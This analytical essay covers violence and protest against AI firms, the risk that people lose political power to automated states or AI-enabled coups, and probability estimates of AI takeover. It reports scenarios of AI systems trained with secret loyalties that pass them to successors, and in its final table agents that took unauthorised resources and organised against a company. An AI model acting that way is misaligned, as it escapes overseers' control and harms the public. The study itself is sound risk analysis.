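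- **Amsterdam.** Police arrested 150 to 200 people at a Microsoft data centre site after some protesters forced their way in. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*, the organizers objected to data centres' use of fossil fuels. The police made the arrests on suspicion of trespassing, so the number does not show how many people were violent.
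- **Anthropic's offices.** A man got into the building and threatened that the company's chief executive would be killed, according to Mediafax's *Efectele dezvoltării IA*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis. Guards or staff stopped him before anyone was hurt.

No attacker in these cases was reported to have lost a job to AI. Opposition to data centres was the declared motive in Indianapolis, in Amsterdam and at the ransacked lab, and fear of extinction seems to have been the motive for the fire at Altman's house. Many Americans fear losing their jobs, which may make some more sympathetic to such attacks. But the attacks are weak evidence about what mass unemployment would do, because the United States had no mass unemployment in 2026.

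Of the three explanations, grievance against a culprit fits best. A better job might not have stopped a man who believes that AI will kill everyone, because he is not weighing his wages against what he could steal. A data centre's neighbours have the clearest grievance against it, since they worry about their water and electricity bills, while a bookkeeper who loses her job to the software running inside may live a thousand miles away. Violence against data centres could therefore grow without any job losses, and might not follow even from large ones.

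There are also very few cases. England had about 13 million people in 1831, so the Swing riots amounted to roughly 230 incidents per million people. Even ten violent incidents in the United States in 2026 would be about 0.03 per million. With numbers this small, two or three more attacks in a year would not establish a trend. CSIS classed the shooting in Indianapolis and the attack on Altman's home as terrorism but found no links between the attackers and no coordinated campaign. Its researchers worry more that part of the movement against AI will come to see violence as legitimate, and one person with that view is enough for an assassination, though not for a riot.

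Most opposition has been peaceful, and some of it has worked. The Week reports that Americans stopped or delayed $64 billion worth of data centres in two years, and that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed local politicians who had approved one. People who can win this way have less reason to use force. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports a worry that talk of AI as inevitable can make people desperate. Someone who believes AI is inevitable may conclude that voting and protest are pointless.

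### Companies' plans for a revolt

AI companies have begun to prepare for public anger. In March 2026, several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election (*AI CEOs are scaring America*, 2026). Axios also cited an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively. By autumn, some executives had hired armed guards, according to Mediafax.

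On 9 October Axios reported that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were working through scenarios for a public and political revolt. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints the report. In these scenarios, the revolt follows a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. The attack might come from escaped AI agents or from a person misusing a public model. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed it runs such exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

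The planning is mostly about legislation. Companies expect new laws after a disaster and are trying to educate members of Congress now to influence those laws. These might include a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced development and a compulsory off-switch. Preparing for a revolt does not show that one is likely, and companies have an obvious interest in shaping the rules.

In the scenarios Axios describes, the trigger is a sudden disaster rather than mass unemployment. A blackout that people could trace to a named company would give millions the same grievance on the same day, whereas job losses would probably come one employer at a time, with many possible culprits. The executives may be right that such a disaster would provoke a faster reaction. But a company that prepares only for a disaster could be unprepared for the slower anger that lost governments votes after financial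 crises.

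## Whether people keep political power once they are not needed

Strikes, riots and lost elections influence governments largely because governments need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. If machines did the work, generated the revenue and carried out the orders, the public could be just as angry and have much less effect.

Some writers conclude that most people would then lose their political power, even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Carvalho argues that a country's output and military strength have until now depended on its population, and he expects elites to undo reforms such as public education once that ends. The conclusion follows only if each of these links holds:

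1. Rulers have served the public partly because they needed it, and not only out of law, habit or conscience.
2. AI replaces people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If it replaced them in only two of these roles, the third might still give them enough leverage.
3. Votes and legal rights lose their force once rulers no longer need the voters.
4. People fail to secure some other protection first.
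5. Those in power want something that conflicts with the public's interests. A ruler who could fund everyone's pension from a thousandth of his income might simply go on paying it, though the pensioners would have no say in the matter.

### Schools, taxes and soldiers

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a state that gets its revenue from AI with one that gets it from oil. Political scientists call the oil-funded state a rentier state, because it earns its money from a resource and has little need to tax its citizens. Drago and Laine argue that other governments build schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Suppose educating a child costs the government 100 and raises her lifetime earnings by 300. At a tax rate of 40%, the government gets back 120. If AI does most of the work and schooling adds only 50 to her earnings, the government gets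 back 20 and loses 80.

An elected government might pay for the school anyway. Governments already spend heavily on people who will never repay them, such as patients in hospices, because voters want them to. Drago and Laine recognize that the powerful also look after ordinary people because those people can remove them from power. The argument depends much more on whether people keep that ability.

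People's political power might not survive if machines also replaced police and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. A government that badly mistreats the people its soldiers come from risks a mutiny, and individual soldiers can refuse an order. Police drones have no family ties to the people they are used against. AI surveillance might also let a government stop a protest before it begins.

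Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to be worse than the curse of oil, because even a dictator with oil needs human officials and guards. He also knows that the oil will run out, which gives him some reason to develop the rest of the economy.

### How economy, culture and state could weaken together

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario they call gradual disempowerment, which could happen without anyone planning it. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but also without trying, because the institutions cannot run without them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labor. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If those wages disappear, more of the economy will serve whoever has money instead, which could eventually mean AI systems.

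Culture is a less obvious case. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out with them, because it needed people to spread it. If AI systems could write and spread ideologies, a destructive one might last much longer. This is the most speculative part of the scenario, since someone would still have to run those systems.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions would keep correcting one another, as when a government regulates a market. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money for lobbying and advertising, which can bring it friendlier laws and a friendlier public, so it can replace more staff. Remedies can also create new dependence. If a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, it prevents poverty, but citizens who used to fund the government now live on its payments, and an official could suspend the payments of anyone who joins a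 protest.

People might not notice for a long time that they were losing power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people could be richer than ever, with less crime and better public services, while making fewer and fewer of the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

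Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out how people organise against changes they dislike. He adds that the expectation of advanced AI could upset politics before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can bring down a sound bank. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect companies and governments to weaken it. Much depends on when people resist, because a movement that waited until machines did the policing would have far less to bargain with. Americans were already blocking data centres in 2026, while they still had their votes and most of their jobs.

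### A coup that needs few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who seizes power illegally normally needs help from thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and within about three hours 190 members had entered the chamber and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later partly credited the reluctance of soldiers and police for this outcome.

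Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance is about 90%. Real officers do not decide independently, since many wait to see which side will win, and coups with thousands of participants sometimes succeed. But a plot that needs fewer people still gives fewer people the chance to stop it.

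Davidson and his co-authors are concerned about three ways in which a small group could get this kind of help:

- A head of state could insist that military and government AI systems obey him personally.
- Someone inside an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to him. If those systems then helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into military networks.

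This route requires much less automation than the gradual one. The plotters have to replace only the people whose cooperation they need. Everyone else may still be working and paying taxes. The plotters must also keep control of their AI systems and hide the plot from rivals with similar AI. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want companies to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to check the systems for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the best ones.

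### Votes granted under threat of revolution

Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly for the claim that states extended rights because they depended on their citizens. They do not test the claim, but other researchers have tested parts of it.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked in 2000 why European elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. They argue that elites could not otherwise commit to redistributing income in the future. Suppose workers can organise a revolt only one year in five, and expect revolution to be worth 4 a year to them. The elite offers them 10 in the year they can revolt but will pay nothing in the other four, so the offer is worth only 2 a year on average, and they revolt. If they had the vote, they could tax the elite 5 every year, which they would prefer to revolution. The elite grants them the vote if doing so costs it less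 than revolution or repression.

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits the theory fairly well. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) counted the Captain Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency and found that places with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. But the Act did not give the vote to the farm workers who had rioted, and most of them could not vote until after 1884. In New Zealand, women won the vote in 1893 through petitions and campaigning, with no prospect of revolution.

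Acemoglu and Robinson's later work also covers the reverse case, in which an elite ends democracy. If voters cost the elite 5 units a year, ending elections would save it 100 over twenty years. A coup would not be worth it if the resulting strikes and mutinies cost 150. With loyal machines and no need for workers, that cost might fall to 20, making the coup worthwhile. This part of the argument depends much more on whether people can resist than on whether they pay taxes.

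### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared taxes in 20 countries over two centuries in *Taxing the Rich* (2016). The largest rises in top rates came with the mass armies of the world wars. The top rate of US income tax, for example, rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Countries that did not mobilize for the First World War raised their top rates much less. Giving more people the vote made little difference by itself.

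Scheve and Stasavage explain this by fairness. When the state conscripted poor men to fight, many people thought it should also "conscript" the wealth of those who stayed home and profited. Another possible explanation is that governments treat people better when they need soldiers. Both explanations imply that an army of machines would weaken the case for taxing the rich, but only the second implies that people would lose power because nobody needed them.

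Wartime service did not reliably bring political rights. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to most women over 30, which left out many of the younger women who had worked in its munitions factories.

The later decline of mass armies is a partial test of whether citizens keep political power when the state needs them less. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and France phased out conscription by 2001. Top tax rates fell over these decades, but citizens kept the vote and social spending kept growing. Those citizens were still workers and taxpayers, however, so this shows only that they could lose their leverage as soldiers, one of the three kinds, without losing their rights.

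Carvalho makes the related claim that advanced economies built welfare states to ward off socialist revolution. This fits Germany, where Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness insurance in 1883 while socialist organisations were illegal. It fits less well in Sweden, where elected Social Democrats built much of the welfare state.

### Oil, Norway and the Gulf

Oil-funded governments are the closest precedent for a government that can do without its citizens' taxes. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross reported that oil-producing developing countries were about 50% more likely than other developing countries to have autocratic governments. He argued that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

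Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that comparing countries confuses the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between them. The Gulf monarchies, for instance, were autocratic before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become more autocratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalized the industry, mainly in the 1970s, and that oil has hindered democracy since then. If they are right, AI would have a similar effect only where its profits reached the rulers.

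Countries with high resource income also differ widely in how their citizens live. The figures below come from Drago and Laine, who take those for Oman and Equatorial Guinea from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog.

| Country | Resource income | Living conditions | Political rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 30% of state revenue | Among the best in the world | Free elections since before the oil |
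| Oman | About $8,000 per person a year, 1995–2014 | Child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 | A sultan rules, and voters cannot remove him |
| Equatorial Guinea | About the same as Oman | Infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 over the same period | One president since 1979, without free elections |

Omanis gained income and welfare without gaining power. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil wealth when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the south until the mid-1970s. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an AI-rich autocrat, because he could detect a rebellion early and defeat it with drones. Welfare also does not protect political rights. Kuwait's citizens receive generous benefits, but in 2024 their emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years.

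The Gulf states also show that a government can need people without giving them power. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but they have no vote, and the authorities can deport those who strike and admit others in their place. Because employers can easily replace them, these workers have little of the leverage that Mohseni describes.

### Whether people could secure their rights first

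Norway is the best evidence that people could keep political power once they are not needed. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and it now has a state fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those with strong democracies did not. Citizens of today's democracies could likewise vote for laws that keep people in command of the police or give everyone a share of AI profits that no minister can suspend.

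But Norway still needs its people, who pay most of its taxes, run its ministries and serve in its army. Its success is therefore weak evidence about a government that needs none of this. Kulveit and colleagues add that rules protecting human influence usually reduce profit or military strength, which creates pressure to evade them. If only some countries adopted such rules, the strongest economies might end up being those whose people had the least power.

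Institutions can also outlast the interests that created them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the most powerful voters in many rich countries. European monarchs kept palaces and incomes long after their governments stopped needing them to rule. Neither case proves that people would keep political power once nobody is needed. A government that cancelled elections to cut pensions would face opposition from the pensioners' children, who still work and serve in the army. The monarchs did lose their power, which Kulveit and colleagues fear will happen to everyone.

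Drago and Laine accept that culture and law can resist economic incentives for a long time, but think the incentives eventually win. One of their examples is ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron later armed much larger armies, and power spread more widely. These changes took centuries, so the example gives little idea of how long a modern constitution would last.

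More hopefully, AI could defend the people who use it. Drago and Laine want systems that answer to individual users, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI "delegates" that represent people's interests in politics. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer might have an AI that reads every new housing law overnight. But a government ministry could run a million copies of the same system, and whoever owns the servers could switch the tenant's copy off. Carvalho warns that AI companies might even gain the power to strike that workers had lost, by denying a whole country access to systems it relied on. AI delegates would therefore help most where users or independent providers controlled the hardware and the courts could enforce that control.

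### Signs that people are losing leverage

Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and Drago and Laine expect this share to rise as AI companies replace workers. The share is easy to track, but it is not enough to show how people will fare. Norway gets about a third of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about the same share from mining, yet most Congolese live in extreme poverty.

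| What people can withhold | Sign that they are losing it | Why the sign could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | A few AI companies supply most state revenue | Strong democracies may spend such money well |
| Work | Strikes no longer interrupt essential services | Unions may be weak for other reasons |
| Obedience | One leader can order armed action that nobody else has to approve or carry out | Governments may keep these arrangements secret |
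| Votes | Policy stops changing after elections | The main parties may simply agree |

Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, including AI's share of national output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Legal complexity is a weak measure, because tax codes were too complex for most people to follow long before AI. Their proposal to track AI's role in the security forces matters more, because there is stronger historical evidence that rulers shared power to avoid revolt than that they did so to raise taxes.

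The most informative cases will be those in which the public and the people in power want different things. Raising benefits while revenue is soaring costs a government almost nothing, so it is little evidence of the public's leverage. It would be much stronger evidence if a government lost an election and handed control of its automated police to the winners.

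## How to put probabilities on the outcomes

Putting a probability on each step of an argument shows how likely they are to all be true, and helps two people who disagree find the step they disagree about.

### Multiplying the steps

Take the claim that AI systems will fight people this century and permanently take control from them. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

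1. Companies build AI far more capable than people: 0.8.
2. The transition is fast: 0.6.
3. The systems' goals clash with people's: 0.5.
4. No bargain holds: 0.4.
5. The AI side wins, and people never regain control: 0.5.

Multiplying these gives 4.8%. Adding 0.1 to each probability gives 11.3%, and subtracting 0.1 from each gives 1.7%. Nobody can judge these probabilities to within 0.1, so "between 2% and 11%" is a more honest answer than "4.8%".

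A common mistake is to judge each step in isolation. Suppose three steps all depend on how careful AI companies are. Each step has a 20% chance if companies are careful and an 80% chance if they are careless, and the two cases are equally likely. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the chance of all three is 0.8% if companies are careful and 51.2% if they are careless, which averages 26%. Multiplying the overall chances gives about half the right answer because it ignores that if the first step happens, companies are probably careless, which makes the next step more likely.

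### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that misaligned AI will seize power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. He considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them.

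| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running total | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised systems may do the work as well |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
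| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents may prompt a response first |
| This grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain the damage |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems might create a good future |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Progress in AI since then bears mostly on the first two premises. Even if both were certain, his other four figures would give a total of only about 10%, so anyone arguing for a much higher total has to address the premises about safety, accidents and people's ability to recover.

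Carlsmith had little confidence in the exact result. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also worried that the number of premises might influence the answer. For example, someone who never assigns more than 90% to a premise can't get above 35% with ten premises, even if each one is nearly certain. He therefore regrouped the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since he already knew the result of the longer version.

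His figure leaves out some dangers from AI, including mass poverty and coups by people who control obedient AI. It also isn't a forecast of war, because AI systems could disempower people largely by peaceful means.

### Adding up separate routes

Chains of steps can also make the danger look too small, because harm may come by a route the chain leaves out. The invented chain covers only a fast transition. A slow one has a 0.4 chance, and might be followed by a clash of goals (0.5), a failed bargain (0.2) and defeat (0.4). With the same 0.8 chance that the AI is built, this route adds 1.3 percentage points, for a total of 6.1%.

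Adding works in that case because a transition can't be both fast and slow, but most routes can overlap. Suppose a coup, a war between states and a takeover by misaligned AI each have a 10% chance. Adding them gives 30%, but this counts futures with two disasters twice. If the three were independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of at least one.

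The three disasters are not independent, because all of them depend partly on a fast transition. This shared cause raises both the chance that none of them happens and the chance that all three do. Suppose a fast transition has a 25% chance, and each disaster has a 40% chance if it comes and none otherwise. Each disaster then has a 10% chance overall. The chance of at least one is about 20%, compared with 27% if they were independent, and the chance of all three is 1.6% instead of 0.1%.

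### Choosing and weighing past cases

A forecaster can also start from how often similar things have happened. Laplace's rule is a common method for events that have never happened. Under this rule, if something happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that a naive use of this rule gives at most about a 1% chance of human extinction in the next century. Counting a hundred centuries without extinction gives 1/102, but *Homo sapiens* has survived about 3,000 centuries, which would give 0.03%. Counting only the eight decades since the first nuclear weapons gives 10% for the next decade alone. Extinction has not happened in any of these periods, so the estimates differ only because of the choice of period.

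War deaths are the most carefully counted evidence of this kind. Clauset (2018) studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began about every two years. None killed a tenth of the world's people, and even the Second World War killed about 3%, including civilians. These records suggest that war is common but rarely threatens humanity.

Data on past wars between states have serious weaknesses as a guide to AI. The Second World War accounts for about half of the battle deaths, so the average depends heavily on one war. Clauset found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from luck. The list also leaves out most colonial conquests, in which one side was far stronger, because the losers were not recognised states.

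Species replacement suggests a much gloomier estimate. Several other human species once shared the world with *Homo sapiens*, and all of them died out. Carlsmith gives two reasons for caution about such comparisons. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can shape the AI systems they build.

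One way to combine these classes is to ask how likely AI is to turn out like each of them. All the figures here are invented:

| Reference class | Chance that people lose control for good, if AI is like this | Chance that AI is like this | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wars between states | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Conquests by much stronger societies | 40% | 20% | 8% |
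| Replacement by a more capable species | 80% | 10% | 8% |

The total is about 17%, and nearly all of it comes from the two classes with the smallest combined weight. Whether new technologies are 1% or 2% dangerous therefore matters much less than whether AI has a 10% or a 5% chance of resembling a new species.

The ordinary average is the better choice here because the classes describe different ways the future could go. Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives extreme answers less influence. With the same figures, that method gives only about 5%, but it is better suited to combining several rough measurements of one quantity.

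### What forecasters were asked

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports expert estimates ranging from almost zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the spread reflects real disagreement, but some comes from comparing answers to different questions.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. One group was asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and the median answer was 5%. Another group was asked how likely these outcomes were as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median answer was 10%. The answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to these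 outcomes, so a change in wording alone can apparently double the answer.

The successor, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. The median on the general question had risen from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Opinion changed less than this suggests, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median jumps once slightly more than half say 10% or higher. Across the three versions of the question, that share rose from about 47% to 51%. Only 10% of the invited researchers responded, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

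The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of people dying within five years. MIT researchers used a far lower threshold when they questioned 272 experts in late 2025. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy would each count, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

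| Who answered | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or equally permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 (Portfolio) | The same | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 (Grace and colleagues) | The same | 3% |
| Experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
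| The same experts | The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| The same experts | AI event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 | 62% |

The MIT panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel could count a single very expensive cyberattack as a catastrophe, so its estimates don't contradict the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. In the 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098. For both questions, they told researchers to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it, so neither forecast predicts how many people will lose their jobs. Even specialists mix up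 these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the 2047 milestone as AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much easier standard.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. That implies a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (80% of 50%), so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast.

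An earlier figure from the Forecasting Research Institute misled readers in a different way. According to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected a claim that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say progress had been rapid. An expert could be certain of that and still think the other 77% would be right that it had not been.

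Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience of a Harvard event was asked a version of the extinction question, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. People worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event. The MIT panel has a similar bias, since 269 of its 272 members had worked on AI risk for at least two years, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

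In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that about 64% called it somewhat or very plausible. This share doesn't measure how probable the researchers thought the risk was, because a person may call a 5% risk plausible.

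### How good the forecasts have been

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) examined 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

The 2024 survey's date of 2042 was 18 years away, which falls within that range. But the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a wait of 45 years, which put the date at 2061. A date that always stayed 20 years in the future would have moved later between the two surveys, but this one moved 19 years earlier. So researchers seem to have responded to evidence, though this doesn't show that their new date is right.

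Recent forecasters have mostly expected too little AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, superforecasters most of all, underestimated AI's scores on several tests. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons.

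In spring 2026, AI again progressed faster than experts had forecast. FRI's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours and 24 minutes. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Claude Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on the same measure.

These errors are a good reason to raise estimates of how fast AI will improve. They are much weaker evidence about whether fast improvement leads to disaster, because nobody can yet score forecasts of that. But FRI's experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely, so superforecasters who expected slow progress may have set their risk figures too low.

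For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 11 sceptics and 11 worried forecasters debated AI risk for weeks in 2023. Even after this, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 0.1%, while the worried group's was about 20%. Both groups saw a large chance of a very bad outcome involving AI over the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come.

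### A filled-in example

A list of probabilities is more useful if each one comes with the evidence behind it and an observation that would change it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) does something similar for Carlsmith's premises. How far an observation should move the estimate for a step depends on how much more likely the observation is if the step is true than if it is false. Suppose investigators found a hidden aim, and that this finding was four times as likely if AI systems' goals clash with people's as if they don't. The odds on that step would go from 1:1 to 4:1, so its probability would rise from 50% to 80%. If nothing else changed, the invented chain's total would rise from 4.8% to 7.7%.

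The table applies this to the claim that AI systems will fight people this century and permanently take control from them. The probabilities are still the invented ones, for readers to replace with their own.

| Step | Evidence for it | Main weakness | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable than people (0.8) | FRI's experts give an 80% chance that most of their panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 | AGI is a lower standard than superintelligence | Lower it if progress on long, difficult tasks stalls for years while spending keeps growing |
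| The transition is fast (0.6) | METR's time horizon doubled about every 89 days after 2024 | Companies were also adding chips, money and staff | Raise it if AI research keeps accelerating after those inputs stop growing |
| Goals clash (0.5) | The agents that attacked Hugging Face took resources nobody had allowed them to use | They were mostly trying to pass a test | Raise it if the same hidden aim appears in unrelated tasks |
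| No bargain holds (0.4) | In the bargaining model, a sudden shift in power makes promises unreliable | Nobody has observed people and AI systems bargaining over power | Lower it if people and AI systems can make agreements that neither side can break cheaply |
| The AI side wins for good (0.5) | Hundreds of agents organised themselves within days, and small groups have conquered large empires | The agents attacked one company, and the best-known conquests are a selection of successes | Lower it if realistic exercises show that people can shut down AI systems and run power grids and armies without them |
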